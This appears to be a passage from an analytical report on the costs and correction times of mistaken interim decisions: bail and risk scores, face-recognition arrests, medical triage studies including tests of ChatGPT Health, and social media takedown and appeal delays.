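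That is good evidence that judges make avoidable mistakes, but the gains came from a simulation in which everyone followed the model. Real judges often override their tools. Another study in the review found that a minority of judges did better than the algorithm they overrode, apparently because they made good use of details in the file that the algorithm lacked.

The existing tools are also not very accurate. Six pretrial instruments, including the PSA, ranged from 0.64 to 0.73 on the usual measure of accuracy, the area under the curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend or miss court has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does neither. A coin toss would get 0.5. Few studies check whether predicted risks match actual rates, so a court often couldn't compare a score with an action threshold.

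Imai and colleagues argue that a risk score answers the wrong question, however accurate it is. It estimates what will happen if the judge releases someone, but the judge needs to know what difference bail would make. They divide defendants into four groups:

- *safe*: no new arrest, whatever the judge decides
- *preventable*: a new arrest only if the judge releases them without bail
- *backlash*: a new arrest only if the judge imposes bail
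- *hopeless*: a new arrest either way

Suppose two people each have a 30 percent risk of a new arrest if released (an invented figure). Bail would reduce the first person's risk to 5 percent and leave the second person's unchanged. Both people get the same risk score, although bail does a lot of good for the first and only harms the second. The researchers propose a *triage score*, which would estimate how likely each person is to belong to each group. Bail is clearly useful only for the preventable group, which may be about one person in 20 if the Dane County estimate is right.

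The researchers have not built such a score for any court. Doing so would be difficult because nobody sees the same person both released and given bail. To evaluate different ways of deciding, the researchers have to assume they can account for everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the defendant's later behaviour. This is more believable in Utah than elsewhere, since they had the same files as the judges. In their results, the case for showing Utah's judges the PSA is stronger the worse one thinks needless bail is.

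### What detention does to a case and a career

Detained people are convicted more often than released people, but this alone doesn't show that detention causes convictions, because judges may be detaining the people with the strongest evidence against them.

Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, avoided this problem by comparing defendants who were assigned to different bail judges. In Philadelphia and Miami, judges were assigned almost at random, and some were much stricter than others. Suppose a strict judge and a lenient one each see 1,000 people. Because of the random assignment, the two groups should be about equally guilty, poor and dangerous. If the strict judge detains 100 more people and the strict judge's group has 14 more convictions, the most likely explanation is that detention raised those 100 people's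 chance of conviction by 14 percentage points.

This reasoning also assumes that the bail judge affects the later outcome only by detaining or releasing the person, and that a strict judge would generally detain anyone a lenient judge would. The result applies only to borderline defendants, about whom judges disagree, and not to those every judge would detain. This limitation matters less for studying interim errors, because a score is most likely to change the decision in borderline cases.

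The figures in the example are invented, except for the effect. The American Economic Association's *Guilty until proven innocent* (2018) reports that, across more than 420,000 defendants, release reduced the chance of conviction by 14 percentage points, mostly because it made people 10.8 points less likely to plead guilty. Dobbie and colleagues think detention weakens a defendant's bargaining position, since someone who would probably have won at trial may still plead guilty to get home.

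A second study of Philadelphia, *Distortion of Justice* (2016), used a similar method and found a smaller effect. Detention raised the chance of conviction by 6.6 percentage points, from an average of about 50 percent. Nearly all of this increase came from guilty pleas by people who would otherwise have been acquitted, entered a diversion programme, or had their charges dropped. Detention also added an average of 140 days to the time people were sentenced to serve. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but both studies point to guilty pleas as the cause.

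Guilty pleas are the clearest example of lasting harm from a mistaken detention. If the detained person pleads guilty, the interim mistake has produced a final conviction, which then looks like proof that the detention was right.

Detention also affects work. Dobbie and Yang report that detained people were nearly 10 percentage points less likely to have a formal job afterwards, and estimate that they lost an average of $29,000 in earnings and benefits over their working lives. The average detained person in the two cities had earned $4,524 a year before the arrest, so the loss equals more than six years of that income. The researchers warn that the underlying estimates are noisy.

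They describe this as the harm done by three days in jail, but the 2018 study counted people as detained if they were still in jail three days after the bail hearing, so the average includes many who stayed for weeks or months. The study shows that being held beyond the third day is harmful, but not how much of the harm had already happened by then, or how much a release on day ten would have prevented.

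Some of that harm probably comes early. A public defender quoted in Dobbie and Yang's *The US Pretrial System* (2021) described clients who lose a job after missing one day of work, or a place in a shelter after missing one curfew. Even a bail hearing on the second day would come too late to prevent those losses.

### The harm of releasing the wrong person

Releasing people also carries risks. In 2009, in the 75 largest American counties, 17 percent of released felony defendants missed a court date and 16 percent were arrested for a new crime within a year, about half of them for felonies. Most people who missed court came back, and only 3 percent were still missing after a year.

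These are averages for people whom judges chose to release, so the rates would presumably be higher among those they detained. An arrest also isn't proof of a crime, and some crimes never lead to an arrest. About 8 percent of released defendants were arrested for a new felony. If we treat that as the risk, then by the action-threshold formula, detaining someone is worthwhile only if the felony would do more than 11 times as much harm as a needless detention. That could be true of a serious assault but is very unlikely for a shoplifting charge.

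Detention stops people from committing crimes outside jail while they are held, but Dobbie and colleagues found no net effect on future crime, because detained people offended more after their cases ended. Dobbie and Yang conclude that detention gets more people to court, but that this benefit is too small to justify the economic harm to borderline defendants. Their evidence supports releasing more of these defendants, but not releasing everyone, since the estimates leave out the people whom all judges consider dangerous.

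A few mistaken releases also end terribly. When a released person is later arrested for murder, the case causes a public outcry and demands for more detention. A judge who needlessly detains someone rarely faces a similar outcry. Judges therefore have a personal reason to be stricter than the total harm would justify, much like a bank that has to refund stolen money but pays almost nothing for wrongly freezing an account.

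### How long it takes to get out

The first chance to correct the error usually comes at the hearing, one or two days after arrest. If the judge sets bail and the person can pay it, T may be under three days. A person who borrows from a bail bondsman typically pays a fee of 10 percent of the bail and doesn't get it back, even if prosecutors drop the case the next day.

Those who can't pay bail may wait much longer. Among felony defendants given cash bail in the 75 largest counties in 2009, 46.9 percent stayed in jail until their case was over, so no interim review shortened their wait. The United States has no central data on pretrial decisions, so there is no reliable national figure for how long it usually takes to get a second bail review or a dismissal.

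Many people who are detained are not convicted, including over 40 percent of those detained in Philadelphia and Miami. In a broader sample of felony defendants in large counties, one in five detained people later had their charges dismissed or were acquitted. Not all of them were innocent, and a judge can reasonably detain someone whom a jury later acquits, but they still suffered the harm of detention without later being found guilty.

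### Arrests on a false face match

A face-recognition program compares an image, often from a security camera, with a database of photographs and returns the people who look most similar. Even a very accurate program can pick out the wrong person when the database is large. If it wrongly matches one face in a million and searches ten million photographs, it will return about ten innocent people, and the real culprit may not be in the database.

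An officer's judgment that the two pictures look alike is weaker evidence than it seems. The software has already searched millions of faces for the closest lookalike, so even a wrong match is likely to show a strong resemblance. Useful confirmation has to come from something other than the face, such as where the person was at the time.

Angela Lipps, the Tennessee woman who spent nearly six months in jail, was a suspect in a bank fraud in North Dakota. Her bank records, which existed before her arrest, eventually showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. Even if the bank had needed two weeks to produce them, checking them before the arrest would have taken less than a tenth of the time she spent in jail, and she would have waited at home.

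The ordinary bail process is badly suited to catching this kind of mistake. At a first hearing, a judge mainly considers whether the person will return to court and whether they are dangerous, and a risk score helps only with those questions. The Constitution requires a judge to review a warrantless arrest soon afterwards, but in Utah the judge does this from the officer's own short statement. If that statement presents a false match as an identification, nothing else in the file is likely to contradict it, and the arrested person has no chance to offer an alibi.

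Waiting for review before acting makes much more sense for a match than for a risk score, because a match concerns the past and a score predicts the future. Payment records, a work schedule or a phone call to an employer can often show within hours or days whether a suspect was in North Dakota last month. No check can establish today whether a defendant will miss a court date in March.

The check can be worth making even if it rarely clears anyone. Suppose it takes a detective an hour or two and costs $100. If a wrongful detention costs the person $29,000, the check pays for itself when it clears one suspect in 290, without counting the value of lost freedom. The main argument against waiting is that a suspect might flee or offend again. This is a serious concern when police are looking for someone violent who may attack again that night, but a much weaker one when the crime is a weeks-old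 fraud and police know the suspect's name and address and can quietly ask for the records first.

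## What happens when medical triage wrongly tells a patient to wait?

In medicine, missing a serious illness is usually more dangerous than raising a false alarm, which is the error police make when they jail the wrong person. If a nurse or a program tells a seriously ill patient that they can wait, the correction has to come before the illness does its damage. If the patient is at home, nobody else may notice that anything is wrong.

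### Levels and queues

Triage sorts patients by how urgently they need care. Many American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, in which a nurse gives each patient one of five levels based on urgency and how many resources the patient will probably need. The Manchester Triage System, used in Europe, has five colours, from red for immediate to blue for non-urgent (Boğa, 2026, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*).

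A patient's triage level determines which queue they join. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff see the most urgent patients immediately and often send the least urgent to a fast track. Patients in the middle typically wait longer. Someone with an unrecognised emergency may therefore be worse off at level 3 than at level 5, the least urgent level.

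Doctors call a miss *under-triage* and a false alarm *over-triage*, and they tolerate much more over-triage. For trauma patients, the American College of Surgeons has suggested accepting 5 percent under-triage and 25 to 35 percent over-triage, according to the review *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care*. Human triage often falls short of that standard. The review cites emergency department studies in which about 60 percent of ratings were accurate and about 23 percent of cases were under-triaged, although a South Korean study found only 5 percent were.

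Over-triage also harms other patients because they share the same doctors. Suppose one doctor spends 20 minutes with each of 12 waiting patients, three of whom are truly urgent. The doctor sees patients rated urgent first, in order of arrival, which is unrelated to how ill they are.

| Patients wrongly rated urgent | Average wait of the three truly urgent patients |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 minutes |
| 3 | 50 minutes |
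| 6 | 80 minutes |
| 9 | 110 minutes |

In the last row everyone has an urgent rating, so triage has achieved nothing.

Each false alarm adds an average of 10 minutes to each urgent patient's wait, or 30 minutes across the three. If the nurse misses one urgent patient but rates everyone else correctly, that patient waits 130 minutes on average, and the three urgent patients together wait 90 minutes longer than they should. A miss therefore adds three times as much waiting for urgent patients as a false alarm, so the action threshold for an urgent rating is 30 / (30 + 90), or 25 percent.

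This calculation treats every minute of waiting as equally harmful and leaves out new arrivals, which a proper queueing model would include. One patient who waits almost two extra hours may be harmed far more than three who each wait ten extra minutes. If so, the threshold would be below 25 percent.

### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that, among other things, suggests how soon someone should see a clinician. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it on 60 short written cases in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results.

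The study ran each vignette under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced obstacles to care such as a lack of insurance. Each response had to recommend one of four options: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians decided which answers were correct.

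ChatGPT Health under-triaged clear emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52 percent), recommending a visit within 24 to 48 hours. It also over-triaged clearly non-urgent cases in 83 of 128 responses (65 percent). Most of these false alarms were one level too high and none sent the patient to an emergency department, so they would mainly lead to unnecessary doctors' appointments.

The 52 percent figure comes from only four vignettes, which covered an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes in which acid builds up in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In some of those responses, ChatGPT Health correctly described a rising carbon dioxide level as an early warning sign, then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, none of its 128 responses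 under-triaged the patient. The study therefore shows a serious weakness with two illnesses that become dangerous as they progress, but it doesn't show that the service misses half of all emergencies.

A companion who played down the symptoms affected the advice only in borderline cases, where the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency. In those cases, the share of responses that changed level rose from 3.3 to 13.3 percent. Only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 that followed a reassuring remark stayed within the range the physicians accepted. The remarks clearly made the advice less stable, but the evidence that they made patients wait too long is much weaker.

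### How much of the error came from the test?

According to Medical Economics, OpenAI objected that it had designed the service for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The researchers' prompt had required a single-letter answer and forbidden clarifying questions.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, checked how much this mattered. They gave the same 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer. On the four emergency vignettes, the measured rate of under-triage changed dramatically:

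| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Letter, with explanation | 17% |
| Patient's own style | Free prose | 50% |
| Patient's own style | Single letter | 21% |

Every miss in the free-prose answers was advice to see a doctor the same day. The four-level scale has no option between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours", so the graders put "today" in the less urgent category. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the advice was to check glucose and ketones immediately and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check. The graders scored the main recommendation and ignored the condition attached to it.

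This criticism is persuasive, but it doesn't show that the models' answers were safe. "Check now, and go if it's high" is good advice for someone who has a meter and reads the whole sentence. Someone who only takes in "get seen today" could delay treatment by several hours. The models also rated the asthma case without test results as less than an emergency in most runs, whatever the format. A clinician who reviewed the answers disagreed that this patient had to go to hospital at once, so part of the measured error reflects disagreement between doctors.

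Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, and they used only one of the 16 conditions for each vignette. In the original data for that condition, ChatGPT Health missed one of the four emergencies. Their replication gives good reason to distrust the 52 percent figure but provides no reliable replacement.

Models have also improved. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reported on GPT-5.5 Instant, which was available to free users. A panel of physicians found that the model's answers missed warning signs or necessary referrals less often than answers written by other physicians, who had unlimited time and internet access. OpenAI ran this evaluation itself and compared written answers, not patient outcomes.

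A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to which triage decisions need a human check. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested the models on 112 vignettes. The chatbots under-triaged emergencies 23 times and reported high confidence every time. A rule that sent only low-confidence cases to a clinician would have caught none of these errors.

The mix of cases in a test also affects the score. Half the vignettes in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* needed immediate emergency care, so a program that sent everyone to hospital would have been right half the time. Among the general public, who mostly have minor complaints, the same program would almost always be wrong.

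### From a good answer to a good decision

In a vignette, someone has already worked out which symptoms matter and written them down. Real patients have to do this themselves, then decide whether to follow the advice.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) reports a randomized study of 1,298 British adults. Each participant imagined being in one or two of ten medical scenarios, listed the conditions they suspected, and chose a course of action on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

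When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 95 percent of the time and chose the right course of action 56 percent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 35 percent of the time and chose the right action less than 45 percent of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at identifying the condition.

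Information got lost in both directions during the conversations. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but many participants didn't include it in their final answer. In an extreme case, two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

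These models date from 2024, and a current one would probably ask better questions. The participants were also acting out an illness, and someone in real pain may describe it differently. The comparison with a control group is still valuable because it shows that people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their case was. Falsely reassuring someone who would have stayed at home anyway does less additional harm than talking someone out of going to hospital.

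Studies of real users are more encouraging. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Cheng, 2026) summarizes a study by Cotte and colleagues, who found that an AI symptom checker reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of care. The review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found under-triage rates of 2 to 17 percent and over-triage rates of 8 to 29 percent. None of the studies it covered reported a serious adverse event caused by AI triage. However, the 17 percent figure came from 877 assessments, a sample that could easily contain no such event even if one occurred in every 1,000.

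In one study in that review, 53 percent of the patients the tool rated as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have recovered or found help elsewhere, but a correct rating does not guarantee that the patient gets emergency care.

### Tools that rank patients inside the hospital

Hospital triage software usually advises a professional instead of the patient. Levin and colleagues studied a machine-learning tool in three American emergency departments. It estimates a patient's risk of death or intensive care, of emergency surgery, and of hospital admission, based on their age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, medical problems and how they arrived. Within seconds it recommends a triage level from 1 to 5, with an explanation, and the nurse can overrule it.

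After the hospitals introduced the tool, the share of patients in the two least urgent levels rose from 24 to 35 percent. The median visit length fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and the researchers attributed about 16 minutes of that drop to the tool. The departments handled 9.6 percent more visits.

This study was a before-and-after comparison between 2021 and 2023, when much else was changing in hospitals, and some of the researchers work for Danaher, a diagnostics company. It analyzed time and money. Moving more patients into the less urgent levels saves everyone time if the new ratings are right, but it could also hide more misses, which a shorter average visit would not reveal.

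In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of ranking in a randomized trial at five English hospital trusts. AI flagged abnormal chest X-rays so that radiologists could read them sooner. The median time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 to 34 hours, according to University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*, but patients did not get a cancer diagnosis significantly sooner, and their cancers were at a similar stage when doctors found them.

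The bottleneck was the wait for a CT scan, which had a median of 53 days with or without the AI, according to ReachMD's *AI Chest X-Ray Prioritization Did Not Shorten Lung Cancer Pathway* (2026). The AI saved 13 hours on the report, about one percent of that wait. The trial changed nothing else about the patients' care, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from faster reports if hospitals also offer faster scans.

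Few other studies measure how these tools affect patients. A systematic review, *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, included only six studies from 2020 to 2025, the smallest with 146 patients. Some tested the tools on patients as they arrived, while others mainly described building a system.

### How much does a delay matter?

The effect of a delay depends on the illness. Waiting overnight does little harm to someone with a sprained ankle, but untreated ketoacidosis can kill within hours.

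*Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) measured delays after triage errors among 5,929 emergency patients with one of three deadly conditions. For a tear in the aorta, under-triage was associated with delays of about 9 minutes in ordering a CT scan and 33 minutes in ordering medication. For a bleed around the brain, the delays were about 2 and 18 minutes. For a major heart attack, under-triage made no significant difference to how soon staff ordered heart tests.

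The researchers think this is because staff rapidly record an electrocardiogram in these patients whatever their triage level. The test detects the heart attack even if the nurse has underestimated it. This correction is unusually robust because it doesn't depend on anyone suspecting that the rating is wrong.

These figures measure delays in ordering care, not deaths. Van Der Haas, Roskamp and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating an AI Decision Support System for the Emergency Department* that overcrowding is associated with more medical errors and higher mortality, which is a less direct link between waiting and death. Crowded departments may differ from quiet ones in other ways, including how ill their patients are, so the association doesn't establish how many deaths waiting causes. It does suggest that sending too many people to hospital can endanger those who most need to be there.

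### Catching the error in time

Staff nearby can reassess a patient in a waiting room. Suppose a nurse rechecks everyone each hour, and each check catches half of the remaining under-triaged patients (invented figures). Correction then takes two hours on average, and one missed patient in 16 is still unrecognised after four hours. Checking every half hour would cut the average to one hour. In practice, later checks may catch fewer than half of the remaining patients, because a nurse who sees the same ambiguous signs may repeat the mistake.

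Patients who wait at the hospital aren't guaranteed a recheck. *When AI Reassures the Dying*, by rawveg, retells a CBC News story about Ashleigh Ronald, who waited seven hours in a Calgary emergency department in increasing pain. She described her symptoms to ChatGPT, which told her she probably had ketoacidosis and needed fluids and insulin. She used that answer to press the nurses for treatment, and tests later confirmed the diagnosis. In this single case, the chatbot provided a second opinion, and she could act on it because nurses were nearby.

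A clinician who checks the machine is a more deliberate second reader. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reported on a study published in *The Lancet* in which 98 patients of a Boston clinic talked to a chatbot in the days before an appointment while doctors watched the conversations live. A doctor could spot a dangerous answer within minutes, but having to watch every conversation means the service will save very little of the doctor's time.

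For a patient waiting at home, the main correction is what doctors call *safety-netting*, advice about which changes should make the patient seek help and how quickly. Chatbots often leave some of it out. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, the advice was complete in 73 percent of relevant ChatGPT responses, 63 percent of Gemini responses and 50 percent of responses from Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. Ramaswamy and colleagues found a more erratic failure in ChatGPT Health. A banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses for one patient with suicidal thoughts, but in none after the researchers added normal laboratory results, which made the patient no safer.

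Asking a question first, a mild form of abstention, can prevent some of these errors. *CARE-Bench* (2026) argues that if someone writes only that they feel dizzy, the best reply may be a question about other symptoms, since weakness on one side would call for an ambulance and a skipped meal might call for a snack. Telephone services have an advantage because trained dispatchers can ask follow-up questions and check whether the answers are plausible, as *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* observes about Germany's medical on-call service.

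The same triage program should therefore use different thresholds in different places. Suppose, using invented figures, that a false alarm causes one unit of harm in a waiting room and five at home, where it means an unnecessary trip to hospital. Suppose also that a miss causes three units for every hour until someone corrects it.

| Where the patient waits | Time to correction | Threshold for an urgent rating |
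|---|---|---|
| Waiting room, with hourly checks | 2 hours | 14% |
| Home, with no follow-up | 24 hours | 6% |
| Home, with a call after 4 hours | 4 hours | 29% |

Without follow-up, a triage program should send people to hospital even when they are very probably fine, which would add to crowding. A phone call after four hours lets it send far fewer, if someone has time to call and the patient answers. The program should still send anyone who might have something like ketoacidosis, because four hours may be too long to wait.

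## What is lost when a post or an account is removed by mistake?

A wrongly removed post loses most of its audience within hours, so restoring it a month later does little good. A wrongly banned account can still be worth restoring after a month, but the harm grows for as long as the ban lasts and becomes permanent if the platform deletes its data.

### From a score to a takedown

Large platforms screen posts in two main ways. A matching program compares an upload's digital fingerprint with those of files already known to be illegal, so it finds only copies of those files. A classifier, a machine-learning model, estimates how likely a new post is to break a particular rule. A platform might remove posts with very high scores immediately, send those with middling scores to a human reviewer, and leave the rest up unless somebody reports them.

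The user then gets a notice and can usually appeal. A person, another program or both may handle the appeal, and if it succeeds the platform puts the post back.

On Facebook and Instagram, a removal can also add a strike to the user's account. A first strike usually brings only a warning, but later ones bring restrictions and eventually a ban, according to the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). The Board reviews moderation decisions by Meta, which owns both platforms. Strikes last for a year, so winning an appeal after the post has lost its audience can still help the user if it also clears the strike.

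### How much harm does a late removal prevent?

Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, modelled harmful posts much as epidemiologists model an infection. Each harmful post directly leads to an average of n* more, such as reshares. Each of those leads to another n*, and so on. Because n* is below 1, the chain eventually dies out, and the expected total, including the original post, is:

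1 + n* + n*² + … = 1 / (1 − n*)

If n* is 0.75, one post becomes four.

Now suppose the platform removes every harmful post after a delay Δ. By then, each has produced only part of its direct offspring, written n*Δ, so the total falls to 1 / (1 − n*Δ). The share of the harm that removal avoids is:

(n* − n*Δ) / (1 − n*Δ)

How much of n* has happened by time Δ depends on the post's half-life, which is the time the post takes to produce half of its direct offspring.

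Schneider and Rizoiu fitted the model to tweets from the second half of 2022 on two topics, about 479,000 under #climatescam and 279,000 under #americafirst and a variant of it. The typical climate post had an n* of 0.75 and a half-life of 7.5 minutes, compared with 0.44 and 14 minutes for the nationalist topic. Removal after 24 hours would avoid 29 percent of the harm for the climate topic and 13 percent for the nationalist one. These are the published results, and the other rows below come from putting the same values into the formula.

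| Removal after | Harm avoided, #climatescam | Harm avoided, #americafirst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 47% | 23% |
| 24 hours | 29% | 13% |
| 48 hours | 26% | 12% |
| 7 days | 20% | 9% |

Removing a post after a day still reduces its spread, even though a day is almost 200 half-lives of the typical climate post. Interest in a post fades quickly at first and then very slowly, so about one in seven of its direct reshares comes after the first day. Preventing those reshares also prevents the further reshares they would have led to, which is why late removal does more good for the more viral topic.

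The model counts posts, not readers or injuries, and it assumes that harmful and harmless posts on a topic spread in the same way. It would work poorly for a post containing someone's home address, because a single reader may be enough to cause the harm.

### The same curve for a lawful post

Suppose a platform wrongly removes a lawful post the moment it appears and restores it a day later. If interest fades as it normally would, the post gets only the reshares that would have come after the first day. On the values above, it loses about 86 percent of its reshares for the climate topic and 80 percent for the nationalist one. Even if the appeal takes an hour, the losses are about 70 and 63 percent, respectively.

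This is an inference from the model, because Schneider and Rizoiu studied the removal of harmful posts, not the restoration of lawful ones. A platform could regain part of the audience by showing a restored post as if it were new. It could also measure the loss directly by comparing the views of restored posts with those of similar posts it took no action against.

The loss depends on when a post is removed as well as how long it stays down. If the climate post stays up for an hour before the platform takes it down for a day, it loses only about 17 percent of its direct reshares, because most of them have already happened. Instant removal therefore maximizes both the harm prevented by correct removals and the harm done by mistaken ones.

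The harm from leaving a bad post up and the harm from taking a lawful one down grow in similar ways over time, so a longer review changes the threshold for removing a post much less than it changed the threshold for acting in the case of the frozen bank account with rent due. The choice depends mainly on how much harm a reader of the bad post suffers or causes, compared with what a reader of the lawful one would have gained.

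Posts last much longer on some platforms than on others. Schneider and Rizoiu quoted Graffius's half-lives from 2023, which Graffius (2026) has since updated in *Lifespan (Half-Life) of Social Media Posts*.

| Platform | Half-life, 2023 | Half-life, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| X (Twitter) | 24 minutes | 52 minutes |
| Facebook | 105 minutes | 86 minutes |
| Instagram | 20 hours | 18 hours |
| LinkedIn | 24 hours | 23 hours |
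| YouTube | 8.8 days | 10.6 days |

A post that is missing for its first 24 hours would lose more than half its likely engagement on every platform in the table except YouTube. The figures are rough. Graffius counts likes and comments as well as shares, and gives TikTok a half-life of zero minutes, which can't be literally true.

### How quickly do platforms act?

In *Delayed takedown of illegal content on social media makes moderation ineffective*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) simulated a network of users who post, read and reshare, with follower links taken from real Twitter data. A tenth of the accounts often posted illegal material. At every step, each illegal post still online had the same chance of being removed, and the researchers varied that chance.

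When removal took less than about nine hours on average, it eliminated 95 to 100 percent of the illegal content and of people's exposure to it. When it took a day, exposure fell by only about 60 percent. Removal made no difference when it took more than 46 days.

A 60 percent reduction is still much better than Schneider and Rizoiu's 29 or 13 percent, probably in part because Truong and colleagues used an average delay instead of a fixed one. With an average delay of one day, more than a quarter of posts are gone within eight hours. The Truong simulation also deletes every copy of a post at once, while the earlier model removes each reshare after its own delay.

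Truong and colleagues used the European Union's public database of moderation decisions to estimate how long illegal posts stay up before platforms remove them. They estimated that half of those removed in 2024 had stayed up for at least 4 days on TikTok, 21 on Facebook, 60 on Instagram and 198 on YouTube. A second method that fitted the slowest cases better gave estimates of close to a year or more on every platform. But these posts are a tiny and perhaps unusual group. Only 8,613 of Facebook's 488 million reports cited illegality, because platforms can more easily cite their own rules.

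The same database should show whether platforms act faster when delay is especially harmful. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When transparency falls short*, examined 1.58 billion decisions by eight platforms in the months around the European Parliament election of June 2024. They found no meaningful change in the number of removals or in how long they took. Facebook acted on some posts about a month after they appeared. LinkedIn removed a batch of comments for election misinformation in September, roughly 45 days after users wrote them. By then, the new Parliament had already elected the Commission's president.

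The platforms wrote these records themselves, and some are plainly wrong. X reported no delay while reporting that people made 99 percent of its decisions. On one day TikTok filed about 12,000 records of videos it had supposedly moderated before anyone published them. Platforms may also have taken steps that the database doesn't capture. Because nobody can trace a record to the original post, outsiders can't use the database to check whether a removal was right.

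### Deadlines for removal and rights to appeal

Lawmakers have mostly worried about platforms failing to remove harmful content. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. An EU regulation requires platforms to remove terrorist content within one hour of a national authority's order.

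Both deadlines have a reasonable basis because waiting does harm, but they differ in what triggers them. The EU rule requires an order from an official, which is some check on the claim, though the official need not be a judge. Under the American law, a request from the person depicted or their representative is enough. That law gives the uploader no right of appeal, and it protects a platform that removes lawful material in good faith. A platform therefore risks a penalty for leaving an image up and almost nothing for wrongly taking one down, so it has good reason to remove doubtful images without looking closely.

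The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on platforms, requires platforms only to act "expeditiously", as Truong and colleagues point out, though Schneider and Rizoiu describe a 24-hour limit. Germany and Austria did have a 24-hour rule for obviously illegal posts before the Act replaced their laws.

Even a strict deadline doesn't cover the time before anyone reports the post. Most platforms told regulators that their median response to a notice in 2024 was under 24 hours, but the removal times above, which are measured from publication, run to weeks or months. Truong and colleagues conclude that deadlines can have only a limited effect on the spread of illegal posts, and may leave reviewers too little time to judge whether a post is illegal.

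The Digital Services Act also does more than the other two laws for people whose posts are removed by mistake. It requires a platform to give reasons for each restriction. The user then has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. A user who loses can go to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide, or 180 in complex cases. The platform must take part in good faith but doesn't have to follow the decision.

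For a post on X, 90 days is about 2,500 half-lives. In the model, a climate post restored that late has lost about 96 percent of its reshares. The user may still want the record corrected, and a ruling may still persuade the platform to treat the next post differently. Getting an account back after 90 days is worth far more than getting a post back, though that is also a long time to be without an account.

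### Showing a post to fewer people

Platforms can also leave a suspicious post up but show it to fewer people, which Howard and Kira (2026) call *demotion* in *Remove or Reduce*. A platform may rank the post lower, stop recommending it, hide it from search, or show it only to the author's followers. Howard and Kira argue that platforms should demote a post instead of removing it when removal would be unnecessary or out of proportion to the harm. For instance, a video promoting an unhealthy body shape may harm someone only when their feed contains hundreds like it.

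Demotion as an interim default can be harsher than it looks for viral posts. Suppose it halves the direct reshares of a post and of every copy. For the typical climate post, n* falls from 0.75 to 0.375, and the expected total number of reshares falls from 3 to 0.6. A lawful post would lose 80 percent of its reshares, nearly as much as if the platform had removed it for a day. A post that people rarely reshare would lose only about half.

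If the post really is harmful, demoting it immediately avoids 60 percent of the harm in the model, about twice as much as removing it a day later. Demotion is therefore a serious alternative to waiting when a platform can't review posts quickly.

The main drawback of demotion is that users may never find out about it, whereas a removal leaves an obvious gap. Howard and Kira quote the Oversight Board's concern that when fact-checkers rate a post false, Meta demotes it without telling the user or allowing an appeal. Users who don't know about a demotion can't challenge it, so a mistake may never be corrected. Platforms that use demotion as a milder step than removal should notify the user and let the demotion lapse unless someone confirms it.

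A label is milder still, since everyone can read the post along with the warning. A wrong label may damage the author's reputation, but it doesn't take away the audience. Labels make sense when readers might believe something false, but they are useless for an intimate picture or a home address, where the harm comes from people seeing it.

### When the whole account goes

On 24 September 2026 Meta shut down the accounts of Jasmine Ault of Toronto. The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human after killing her accounts* (2026) reported that she lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile, an Instagram account from 2011 and another for her dog. She could reach only chatbots, which couldn't fix the problem. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), relaying an interview with CBC News, reported that within minutes of appealing she learned that her case was closed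 and that she could not appeal again. Meta told her only that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules".

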